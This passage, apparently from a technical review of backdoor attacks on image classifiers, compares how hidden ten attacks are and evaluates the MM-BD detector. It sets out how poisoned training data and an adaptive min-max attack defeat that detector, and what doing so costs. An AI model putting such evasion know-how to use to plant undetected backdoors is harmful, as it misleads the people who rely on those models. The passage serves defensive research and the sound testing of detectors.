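$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

Total change and peak change can rank the same triggers in opposite orders. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch had a total of 13.2 and a peak of 0.811, while the blended pattern had a total of 230 and a peak of 0.191. The patch alters a few values by most of their range. Blending alters the image's 3,072 values by an average of 230/3,072 = 0.075, or about 19 of 255 brightness levels. An attacker can therefore make either trigger look stealthier by choosing which measure to report.

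A low LPIPS score on small images may not mean that a trigger is hard to see. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch and WaNet's warp have nearly the same score (0.0044 and 0.0043), but viewers in *Hide and Seek* found patches far easier to spot than warps. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different pictures.

In feature space, one of the measures is the silhouette score. For each image, let $a$ be its average distance to other images in its own group (clean or poisoned) and $b$ its average distance to the other group:

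$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If $a = 2$ and $b = 8$, the score is 0.75, and the groups are easy to separate. If both distances are 5, the score is 0. On CIFAR-10, BadNets scored 0.507 at a 5% poisoning rate, and Adap-Patch scored 0.050 at 0.3%.

The silhouette score has a weakness when poisoned images split up by their original class, as WaNet's do. The poisoned group is then scattered, which lowers the score even if each piece lies well away from the clean images. Tajalli and colleagues therefore add a measure that takes one source class at a time, the Class-Specific Davies–Bouldin Index:

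$$\mathrm{CDBI} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \frac{S(B_t) + S(P_p)}{\|\mu_{B_t} - \mu_{P_p}\|}$$

$B_t$ is the set of clean images of the target class, $P_p$ is the set of poisoned images from source class $p$, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of source classes. $S$ is the average distance of a set's members from its centre $\mu$. If the two spreads are 2 and 1 and the centres are 6 apart, the ratio is $(2 + 1)/6 = 0.5$. If the centres are only 1.5 apart, the ratio is $(2 + 1)/1.5 = 2$, which indicates more overlap and a smaller footprint.

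For the weights, Tajalli and colleagues use the bound on a channel's Lipschitz constant, as in Lipschitz pruning, and the trigger-activated change. A channel can score high on one and low on the other, so they also calculate

$$\mathrm{TUP}_j = \frac{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{\text{backdoored}}}{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{\text{clean}}} \times \mathrm{UCLC}_j$$

where TAC is the trigger-activated change of channel $j$ and UCLC is its Lipschitz bound. Dividing by the response of a clean network removes the part that comes from the trigger simply being large. If channel $j$ responds to the trigger three times as strongly as in a clean network and has a bound of 2, its TUP is 6.

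DFBA shows why one number for the weights isn't enough. Its backdoor runs through a single channel in each layer. On CIFAR-10, that channel produced a trigger-activated change of 413, while no other attack exceeded 14.3. Yet DFBA's TUP was 10.2, lower than the 16.2 for BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate, because Tajalli and colleagues average TUP over all the channels in the last convolutional layer.

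### Ten attacks compared

The next table summarizes the study. Each figure is an average percentile rank within a dataset, where 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 is the largest.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Image | Features | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
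| BppAttack | Training | **0.15** | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | **0.23** | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | **0.19** |
| DFST | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack leaves the smallest footprint in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. Each attack was designed to hide where its footprint is smallest, so the measures capture what the designers intended. Grond comes closest to hiding in all three places, since its worst rank is 0.42.

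The correlations between measures show the same pattern. Within each dataset, the rank correlation averaged +0.69 between two measures of the image, +0.61 between two measures of the features, and +0.50 between two measures of the weights. It averaged −0.09 between image and feature measures and −0.28 between image and weight measures, but +0.42 between feature and weight measures.

Tajalli and colleagues interpret the negative figure as a trade-off, in which a fainter trigger tends to leave a larger mark on the weights. The evidence for this is thin, because ten attacks are too few to rule out a correlation of zero. When they pooled the datasets and resampled whole attacks to estimate the uncertainty, the average correlation between image and weights was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to +0.07. They have much stronger evidence that measures of the same kind agree better than measures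 of different kinds. The average difference was 0.50, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62, so a good score on one kind of measure is only weak evidence of a good score on another.

A lower Lipschitz bound counts as a smaller footprint, but a defender who knew what a clean network should look like might find an unusually low bound suspicious. Percentile ranks hide this possibility. On CIFAR-10, Grond's largest bound was 3.6 at the higher poisoning rate, compared with 6.1 for the clean network. Its largest bound was also below the clean network's on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. Lipschitz pruning would miss these low bounds because it removes only channels with unusually high ones.

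The study also compares footprints with the results of ten defenses on two of the datasets. After adjusting for the dataset and the initial ASR, Tajalli and colleagues found that a small footprint helped an attack mostly against defenses that examine the place where that footprint is measured. For example, small changes to the image were associated with evading trigger reverse-engineering, and small footprints in the weights with surviving pruning.

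### When a small footprint means a failed attack

A small distance between the features of clean and triggered images can mean that the network never learned the backdoor, so distance alone doesn't show how well an attack hides. On Tiny-ImageNet, BppAttack at a 0.3% poisoning rate had a distance of 0.049 but an ASR of only 4.7%. At a 5% rate, the distance was 1.36 and the ASR was 98.4%.

On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch had an ASR of 92.2% at a 0.3% poisoning rate but only 30.1% at 5%. The same distance was 1.91 at the 0.3% rate and 0.77 at 5%, so the weaker attack appears to hide better. By silhouette score (0.050 and 0.254), it appears to hide worse. Because the ASR at 5% is so low, neither figure for that rate is good evidence of how well a working backdoor hides.

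Even repeated runs of the same attack can differ in this way. When Tajalli and colleagues ran WaNet on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, poisoning 5% of the data, its ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and its footprint was smaller in the two runs with the weaker backdoor. Nguyen and Tran had reported nearly constant results over eight warping fields, but they poisoned 10% of the data.

To check their main result, Tajalli and colleagues excluded configurations with an ASR below 60%, and then those below 80%. The same three attacks had the smallest footprints each time. But Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one configuration left at the 80% limit, so the researchers trained both attacks 14 more times on CIFAR-10. In all 15 runs, Adap-Patch had a lower silhouette score than any of 28 comparison models, and Grond had a lower Lipschitz bound.

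Those 28 models carried only BadNets, blended, WaNet and BppAttack backdoors, so the check leaves out Narcissus, Adap-Patch's closest rival. At a 0.3% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, Narcissus had a higher ASR than Adap-Patch, at 98.9%, and did better on all three feature measures, though only by 1.90 to 1.91 on one of them. Adap-Patch ranks first at the strict limit because its one remaining configuration is compared with an average over five configurations for Narcissus. An attacker who doesn't mind a conspicuous test image may therefore do as well with Narcissus.

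### What hiding costs the attacker

The study found almost no trade-off between a faint trigger and a high ASR. BppAttack and DFBA leave the smallest footprints in the image and still reach an ASR close to 100%. In the features and weights, the smallest footprints go with weaker attacks. Adap-Patch on Tiny-ImageNet has the smallest footprint in feature space, with an ASR of 41.6%. Among the best compromises between ASR and footprint in the weights, Grond on CIFAR-10 has the two smallest footprints, with ASRs of 76.6% and 92.9%.

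BppAttack and DFBA can use faint triggers more easily because the attacker does more than supply data. Teaching a network a faint trigger is hard, as Liu and colleagues' viewing study shows. The noise in backdoor attacks was stronger and easier to notice than the noise in evasion attacks, which don't have to teach the network anything. Controlling training doesn't remove this difficulty entirely. When Nguyen and Tran weakened WaNet's warp, the attack success rate fell, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same.

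A very faint trigger may also be fragile. Doan and colleagues report that LIRA worked about equally well with pixel-change limits from 0.001 to 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, and rounding would erase the trigger when the picture was saved as an ordinary image file. At that strength, LIRA could only work if the attacker fed unrounded numbers directly into the network. In the LADDER experiments, the fainter of two triggers also lost more of its ASR to filtering and compression. A trigger that has to survive a camera, a file format or an upload needs to be stronger, which makes it easier to find.

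### How far to trust the measurements

Across five training runs with different seeds, the feature measures and TUP typically varied by 1% to 7%, but the Lipschitz bound and the trigger-activated change varied by about 17%. The Lipschitz bound ranked four attacks in a different order with almost every seed. For these last two measures, a single run is weak evidence of a difference between attacks unless the gap is as large as DFBA's.

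Another problem with the silhouette score and CDBI is that Tajalli and colleagues calculate them after using t-SNE to reduce the 512 features to a two-dimensional map, which doesn't preserve distances. On the two CIFAR datasets, the CDBI ranking on the map had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the ranking on the original features. They recommend using CDBI only to compare attacks on the same kind of map.

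The results also depend on the type of network. Feature-space rankings for the ResNet18 agreed well with those for a VGG16, but much less with those for a small vision transformer. On the transformer, WaNet's attack success rate was 22.1% and BppAttack's was 3.5%. The study doesn't report weight measures for the transformer because they rely on convolutional channels.

A defender also couldn't make most of these measurements. The Lipschitz bound requires only the weights, but all the others require clean images and either the trigger or a list of the poisoned samples, which a defender wouldn't have. The measurements are useful for testing attacks in a laboratory, but a large footprint there doesn't mean that a defender could find the backdoor in practice. Tajalli and colleagues warn that attackers could optimize against any fixed set of measures. An attack with a small footprint might therefore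 still leave a detectable mark that the set doesn't cover.

### A limit on size doesn't hide a trigger

Limiting the size of a trigger does not always make an attack stealthy, although many attackers claim it does. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this approach fails completely. In vertical federated learning, several organizations hold different information about the same people. For example, an insurer might train a risk model with a fitness-watch maker. The watch company converts each customer's data into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and sends only that to the insurer, who has the labels. A dishonest watch company can put a trigger directly into the embedding, which contains no picture for anyone to inspect.

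In the BackSplitVFL attack, the attacker keeps the norm of each triggered embedding within the largest norm found among clean ones. This limit is loose because the largest clean norm is an outlier. Suppose 99% of clean embeddings have a norm below 12 and the largest has a norm of 30. A triggered embedding with a norm of 29 is within the limit, but a defender who flags everything above 12 will catch it and wrongly flag only 1% of clean inputs. Zhao and colleagues show that a check at the 99% level easily detects the attack.

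They argue that researchers should define stealth by what the defender can see, and measure it by how well a detector separates triggered embeddings from the full range of clean ones. Stealth in images should be measured the same way. A cap of 16 brightness levels limits how much a picture can differ from its original, but a reviewer without the original judges it against other pictures.

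## Testing defenses with published advanced attacks

Researchers usually choose which defenses to test a new attack on and which attacks to test a new defense on, so either can look strong because its opponents were weak. MM-BD, a defense released as a preprint in 2022 and published at a conference in 2024, is a useful case for judging what such tests can establish. Its inventors tested it on basic attacks, four advanced attacks and an attack they built to defeat it, and other researchers have tested it since.

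### The maximum-margin statistic

MM-BD flags a class whose maximum margin is abnormally large. For class $c$, that margin is

$$r_c = \max_{x}\Big[g_c(x) - \max_{k \ne c} g_k(x)\Big]$$

Here $g_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$, and $x$ can be any image with legal pixel values. Wang and colleagues follow the gradient from 30 random starts and keep the largest margin they find. The search takes about 27 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network on one graphics card, compared with 308 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

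Wang and colleagues expect the target class to have an unusually large maximum margin because the trigger is much the same in every poisoned image, while real images of a class such as birds vary a lot. The network therefore learns the trigger too well, which raises the target class's logit and lowers the others. When they maximized only the "deer" logit in a network with a deer backdoor, the other logits fell well below those in a clean network.

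They also give an argument for a linear model. Suppose the model classifies every training image with a margin of at least $\tau$. A clean dog then favors "dog" over "bird" by at least $\tau$, and the same dog with an additive trigger $v$ favors "bird" over "dog" by at least $\tau$. Since the logits are linear, the trigger alone must account for the whole swing:

$$g_{bird}(v) - g_{dog}(v) \ge 2\tau$$

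If $\tau$ is 3, the trigger contributes at least 6, while an ordinary image is guaranteed a margin of only 3. But both numbers are minimums, so a clean class with very distinctive features could still have a larger maximum margin than the target class.

To decide whether the largest statistic, $r_{max}$, is abnormal, the defender fits a gamma distribution to the statistics of the other classes. If $H_0(r)$ is the share of that distribution below $r$ and $K$ is the number of classes, the p-value is

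$$pv = 1 - H_0(r_{max})^{K-1}$$

The exponent accounts for the tendency of the largest of many values to be large anyway. With ten classes, $H_0(r_{max}) = 0.999$ gives $1 - 0.999^9 = 0.009$, which counts as a detection at the usual threshold of 0.05, but $H_0(r_{max}) = 0.99$ gives 0.086, which does not. Detection requires $H_0(r_{max})$ to be above about 0.9943, so the defender has to estimate the far tail of a distribution from nine numbers.

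This makes the p-value unreliable. A threshold of 0.05 should flag 5% of clean networks, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged 11.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of classes. Leaving out the largest statistic probably adds to the problem, because in a clean network that value belongs to the same distribution as the rest, and without it the fitted curve is too narrow. At a threshold of 0.005, MM-BD flagged no clean networks, but its detection rate on basic attacks fell from 91.3% to 82.3%. A defender would have to test that threshold on new networks before adopting it, because the evidence for it comes from these same results.

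A clean network can also have a large margin because one class has far more training images than the others. Poisoning with wrong labels also enlarges the target class, so Wang and colleagues checked whether MM-BD was only detecting the imbalance. They trained a network on poisoned data with 4,000 images in every class, and the p-value was 0.00000027, still far below the threshold.

### Four advanced attacks on CIFAR-10

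The advanced attacks in the paper are the input-aware attack, WaNet, the label-smoothed attack and the Label-Consistent attack, which keeps correct labels. The attacker controls training in the first two but only supplies data designed with a surrogate model in the others. A detection counts only if MM-BD also identifies the correct target class. The last column of the table gives the ASR after applying a repair method from the same paper.

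| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR | Networks detected | ASR after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-Consistent | 0.4% | 11.3% | 1 of 10 | 1.7% |
| Label-Consistent | 1.5% | 65.1% | 6 of 10 | 1.7% |
| Label-Consistent | 6% | 88.3% | 8 of 10 | 1.6% |
| Label-Consistent | 25% | 94.1% | 10 of 10 | 1.8% |
| Input-aware | 10% | 99.4% | 8 of 10 | 12.3% |
| WaNet | 10% | 96.5% | 10 of 10 | 8.7% |
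| Label-smoothed | 0.16% | 81.5% | 1 of 1 | 2.3% |
| Label-smoothed | 0.4% | 97.0% | 1 of 1 | 3.5% |
| Label-smoothed | 1% | 99.9% | 1 of 1 | 1.1% |

Wang and colleagues don't say what the rates are percentages of. For the Label-Consistent attack, they must be percentages of the target class, because the attack alters only images of that class. The class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the attack can't poison 25% of the whole set. A quarter of the class is 1,250 images, or 2.5% of the whole set. The other three rates come to 20, 75 and 300 images. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry also used 75, 300 and 1,250 images when they introduced the attack.

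MM-BD found more of these backdoors as the attack got stronger. The single detection at 0.4% hardly matters, because an attack with an ASR of 11% has mostly failed. The amount of poison and the ASR rise together in these rows, so we can't tell which of the two makes a backdoor easier to find.

Ten networks per attack are also too few for precise conclusions. If MM-BD detects 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. For 10 of 10 it runs from 69% to 100%, so the difference between WaNet and the input-aware attack could easily be due to chance. One detection out of one is consistent with a true rate of 3%. But the change from 1 of 10 to 10 of 10 is much too large to be due to chance.

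The repair method puts a ceiling on how active each neuron can get. The defender takes a few clean images, 20 per class in these tests, and looks for the lowest ceilings that keep accuracy on them at or above a set level:

$$\min_{z} \sum_{l} \|z_l\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{accuracy}(z) \ge 0.95$$

where $z_l$ lists the ceilings in layer $l$. If a neuron reaches 3 on clean images and 12 on triggered ones, a ceiling of 3 removes most of the trigger's effect without changing the clean predictions.

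The repair worked on all four attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 4.3 percentage points. It doesn't require a backdoor to be detected first, so it also lowered the ASR in networks that MM-BD had missed. But it failed on one of the basic attacks, the faint chessboard pattern. The ASR stayed above 99% with 20 clean images per class and above 50% with 500. Wang and colleagues found that this pattern slightly raises the activity of many neurons, so no ceiling on neuron activity can block it without also affecting clean images.

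### When every class is a target

In an all-to-all attack, every class is the target for images of some other class. All ten maximum margins are then large, so the defender has no normal ones to compare them with. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes MM-BD's p-value useless.

The margins can still help identify target classes. Wang and colleagues made ten all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 and compared the margins with those of ten clean networks. Averaged over thresholds with false positive rates of up to 25%, the margins identified about 99% of the target classes. But a defender needs clean networks for the same task to set such a threshold, and MM-BD is meant for defenders who have none. These attacks also used a separate trigger for each pair of classes, so the result may not apply to the original all-to-all attack in *BadNets*, which uses a single trigger for all of them.

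### An attack designed to defeat MM-BD

An attacker who knows the defense and controls training can lower the statistic that the defense measures. Starting from a backdoored network with weights $\phi$, the attacker continues training to minimize

$$\beta_T L_{clean}(\phi) + \beta_B L_{trigger}(\phi) + \beta_M \max_x \Big[g_t(x;\phi) - \max_{k \ne t} g_k(x;\phi)\Big]$$

The first term keeps clean images correctly classified, the second sends triggered images to the target class $t$, and the third is that class's maximum margin. This is a min-max problem because the attacker must run MM-BD's search to find the largest margin before each weight update that reduces it.

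Wang and colleagues tried three values of $\beta_M$. At the largest, 0.0001, MM-BD no longer detected the backdoor, but the ASR and clean accuracy both fell by what the paper calls a moderate amount. A single pass through the data took 62 minutes, whereas all 60 passes of ordinary training took 35 minutes.

A stronger version of the attack also raises the margins of the other classes. The last term becomes

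$$r_t(\phi) - \sum_{s \ne t} r_s(\phi)$$

A target margin of 60 stands out if the other classes' margins are near 20, but not if they are near 55. With $\beta_M$ at only 0.00001, the network had an ASR of 96.0% and a clean accuracy of 88.8%, with the latter about two to three points lower than in ordinary backdoored networks. MM-BD gave it a p-value of 0.34 and missed it. The attacker had to search for the maximum margin of all ten classes instead of one, so each pass took 642 minutes.

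This computation takes 642 minutes, or less than 11 hours, on a single consumer graphics card. At a dollar an hour, it would cost about $11, and the attacker pays once for a network that many people may download, so it is a smaller obstacle than Wang and colleagues suggest. The time grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and the same time per search, one pass would take about 45 days on one card, but the searches for different classes are independent, so an attacker with more cards could run them in parallel. Full control of training is much harder to get, but a dishonest contractor already has it, along with the hardware.

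The conference's reviewers listed "Not robust against adaptive attacks" among their concerns, and Wang and colleagues accepted the review as written. The repair method did reduce the first version's attack success rate to 2.3% on average, with a clean accuracy of 85.8%. Wang and colleagues report no repair results for the stronger version. Neither version was designed to evade the repair. An attacker who expected the repair could start with a faint pattern like the chessboard, which already survives it.

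### Cheaper ways to escape detection

The argument about attackers' effort matters less if simpler attacks also evade detection. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, by two of MM-BD's inventors and a colleague, retested MM-BD. For the main attacks, it used the lowest poisoning rates that still gave an ASR near 90%. It also tested MM-BD with class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), an improved version that needs ten clean images per class.

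CSO deals with the gap in the linear argument, where a clean class has a larger margin than the target. Suppose a clean class has a weight vector of length 4, all of it from the class's own features. The target class has 3 from its own features and 2 from the trigger, at right angles to each other, so its length is $\sqrt{9+4} \approx 3.6$. The clean class looks more suspicious. If the defender searches only in directions at right angles to each class's own features, the clean class scores 0 and the target scores 2. In a real network, the defender subtracts a penalty from the margin when the features of the input resemble those of clean images from the class:

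$$\max_x \Big[g_c(x) - \max_{k \ne c} g_k(x)\Big] - \lambda\, C_c(x)$$

where $C_c(x)$ measures the resemblance and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10. Each detection rate comes from ten networks, each tested five times with different random starts. A dash means the paper gives no ASR for that test. The trigger works on images from any class unless the table says otherwise.

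| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets-style patch | 0.1% | 99.9% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, one source class | 0.1% | 92.2% | 66% | 96% |
| The same, plus true-label images | 0.1% + 0.1% | 92.1% | 40% | 70% |
| WaNet | 5% | 84.5% | 90% | 88% |
| Input-aware | 5% | 91.7% | 76% | 84% |
| Label-Consistent | 5% | 88.5% | 30% | 76% |
| BppAttack | 1% | 99.6% | 0% | 36% |
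| BppAttack | 10% | – | 66% | 88% |
| Narcissus | Original settings | – | 16% | 56% |
| Discriminator attack | Original settings | – | 0% | 40% |

The BppAttack results are the most damaging for MM-BD. Wang and colleagues claim that the margin reveals any backdoor with a sufficiently high ASR, but MM-BD never detected BppAttack at a 1% poisoning rate, even though the attack's ASR was 99.6%. It detected WaNet, which had a lower ASR, in 90% of trials. When the attacker raised the poisoning rate to 10%, MM-BD detected BppAttack in 66% of trials. This fits the idea that the network overfits a trigger that appears often in its training data, so the amount of poison may matter more than the ASR. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because on traffic signs MM-BD detected BppAttack in every trial at the same 1% rate.

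The discriminator attack of Tan and Shokri also evaded MM-BD completely. It makes the features of triggered images resemble those of real target-class images, so the classifier's target-class output is less likely to respond to anything unusual.

Even an attacker with no surrogate and no control of training can lower the detection rate. In the third row of the table, the attacker puts the patch on 50 images of one source class and relabels them, then puts it on 50 images of other classes and keeps their true labels. These extra images teach the network not to respond to the patch on other classes, which is meant to avoid accidental errors that might reveal the backdoor. The share of other images that the trigger misdirects fell from 54% to 25%. With 150 true-label images, the ASR was still 88.9%, and even the CSO version detected only 46% of the backdoors.

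Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, describe an even cheaper attack, which keeps correct labels. The trigger makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker. Neighboring pixels in a natural photograph usually have similar values, so a pattern that changes sign at every pixel stands out statistically from the picture. Yang and colleagues derive it by maximizing the size of the shift relative to the natural variation of images:

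$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le 1} \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how pixel values vary together. They replace $\Sigma^{-1}$ with a simple model in which each pixel resembles its four neighbors, use the same pattern in all three color channels, and get the checkerboard as an exact solution. An attacker can therefore make the trigger without a surrogate or any data, and needs only some target-class images to put it on.

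Changing 20 CIFAR-10 images by 10 brightness levels gave an attack success rate of 95.7%, while a random pattern of the same strength reached at most 4.2%. The attack is an exception to the rule that an effective clean-label attack needs a surrogate model when few images are poisoned. Preparing the poisoned images took less than a tenth of a second.

MM-BD missed the backdoor, giving the attacked network a p-value of 0.99. The target class's maximum margin was 5.03, within the other classes' range of 4.73 to 5.96. The p-value was the same on 100 ImageNet classes, where the attacker altered 520 images, or about 40% of the target class. The altered images' correct labels are a more likely reason for the failure than the pattern, since Wang and colleagues used MM-BD to detect 90% of backdoors that used a fainter chessboard with 2,000 mislabeled images. Yang and colleagues report only one p-value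 for each dataset, so the evidence is limited, but the attacker didn't have to optimize anything against MM-BD to evade it.

The horizontal class backdoor of Ma and colleagues also escaped when the attacker accepted an attack success rate near 90%. The difficulty of the min-max attack therefore protects a defender only from attackers who haven't found an easier attack.

### Which opponents researchers choose

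A contest is a harder test, because the defender doesn't choose the attacks. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes the winning entries in the Rayan AI Contest, where one task was to tell clean networks from backdoored ones. The attackers could poison data and influence training, and their triggers could be label-consistent or differ from image to image. Plain MM-BD classified about 60% of the networks correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing if half of them had backdoors. The winning team modified MM-BD to search in feature space, use better starting points and apply a different statistical rule, and reports much higher accuracy.

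Recent attack papers often test against old defenses. *BadBone* (2026), on backdoors in pretrained image networks that users adapt with visual prompts, uses Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD for detection. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) presents an attack that plants a backdoor while compressing a network by lowering the precision of its numbers. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) covers backdoors that exploit the changes compilation makes to a network. The table compares their choices with those in the papers on MM-BD and *Checkerboard*.

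| Paper | What it proposes | Opponents it lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Detector | Five basic triggers, Label-Consistent, input-aware, WaNet, label-smoothed |
| *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* | Detector | Four basic triggers, WaNet, input-aware, Label-Consistent, BppAttack; in the appendix, Narcissus, the discriminator attack and three others |
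| *BadBone* | Attack | Neural Cleanse, ABS, MNTD; three methods for removing backdoors |
| *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* | Attack | Neural Cleanse, UMD, DBS, MNTD, TED |
| *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* | Attack | Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD, STRIP |
| Yang and colleagues | Attack | MM-BD, BTI-DBF, Anti-Backdoor Learning, FT-SAM, PoisonSpot, Beatrix, FREAK; twelve more in the appendix |

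Three of the four attack papers include the 2019 defense Neural Cleanse in their lists. It looks for a small patch, so an attack may evade it only because it uses a different kind of trigger. It is still worth including because it isn't always easy to evade. In the quantization paper, it detected most of the backdoored networks, although the attack lowered the suspicion score of the true target class. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the defense has to identify the right class, and a paper should state whether it requires this.

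Neither list of attacks for MM-BD includes weight editing. This is a serious gap because the proof by Cao and colleagues that some defenses can't detect DFBA should also apply to MM-BD, as long as none of the images in its search activates the backdoor path.

*BackdoorBench* (2024) runs many attacks and defenses under common conditions to address the problem of hand-picked opponents. It covers 11,492 attack-defense pairings across five poisoning rates, four network architectures and four datasets. It was built because differences in settings between papers lead to unfair comparisons and sometimes to false conclusions. In the retest of MM-BD, for example, changing only the poisoning rate moved the result for BppAttack from 0% to 66%. But a benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance, so it can't show how a defense performs against an attacker who has studied that defense.

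### What a sound test reports

A test report should state what the attacker controls and what the defender has access to. The min-max attack requires control of training, so a defense that fails against it is still useful to someone who trains their own network on data from the web. A defense that fails against 50 mislabeled images and 50 correctly labeled ones isn't safe for that person, because the attacker only has to get those images into the training data. Results for a defender who has the training data don't apply to someone who only has the finished network.

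Readers also need the ASR before the defense for each attack and poisoning rate. Without it, MM-BD's 1 detection in 10 on the weakest Label-Consistent attack would look like a bad failure. The poisoning rate should be near the lowest at which the attack works, since a careful attacker would use that rate. Two other detectors in the CSO experiments, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, had published detection rates of 95% and 100% for BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate. At 0.1%, where the attack still worked almost perfectly, they detected 54% and 72%. Reporting the ASR on a clean network also helps, because some optimized triggers fool clean networks too.

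False positives matter as much as detections. As published, BTI-DBF flags every network, clean or not, so it can only suggest a target class to someone who already knows the network has a backdoor. MM-BD is far better, but it still flags many clean networks. On CIFAR-10, its detection rate was 91.3% and its false positive rate was 11.3%. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 downloaded networks had backdoors, MM-BD would find about 9 of them and also flag about 112 clean ones. In the retest, MM-BD flagged clean networks in 14% of the trials on CIFAR-10, 24% on traffic signs and 22% on a subset of TinyImageNet. CSO lowered these figures to 4%, 14% and 12%.

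Both kinds of result are less certain when few networks are tested. *BadBone* tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored networks, and even a detector that misses all six could have a true detection rate as high as 46%. With 80 detections in 100 networks, the 95% interval would run from about 71% to 87%. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 5%, a researcher needs about 60 clean networks with none flagged. Running a detector five times on the same ten networks measures how much its results vary with its random starts, but doesn't replace training more networks.

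Finally, researchers should test the defense against an attack adapted to it, and report the resources the attack needs, its remaining ASR and its clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues did this well, and published an attack that beats their own detector. The CSO researchers tried Adap-Blend, which CSO detected in 98% of trials, and an attack that uses pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog". The second attack was meant to make the trigger's features overlap with those of the class, but CSO still detected at least 90% of the backdoors. In both attacks, however, the attacker only changes the data. An attacker who controls training could add CSO's own statistic to the loss, as in the min-max attack on MM-BD, which would be a much harder test. If such an attack fails, the researchers should also show that training lowered the statistic, because otherwise the attack may have failed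 because it was poorly optimized and not because the defense is strong.
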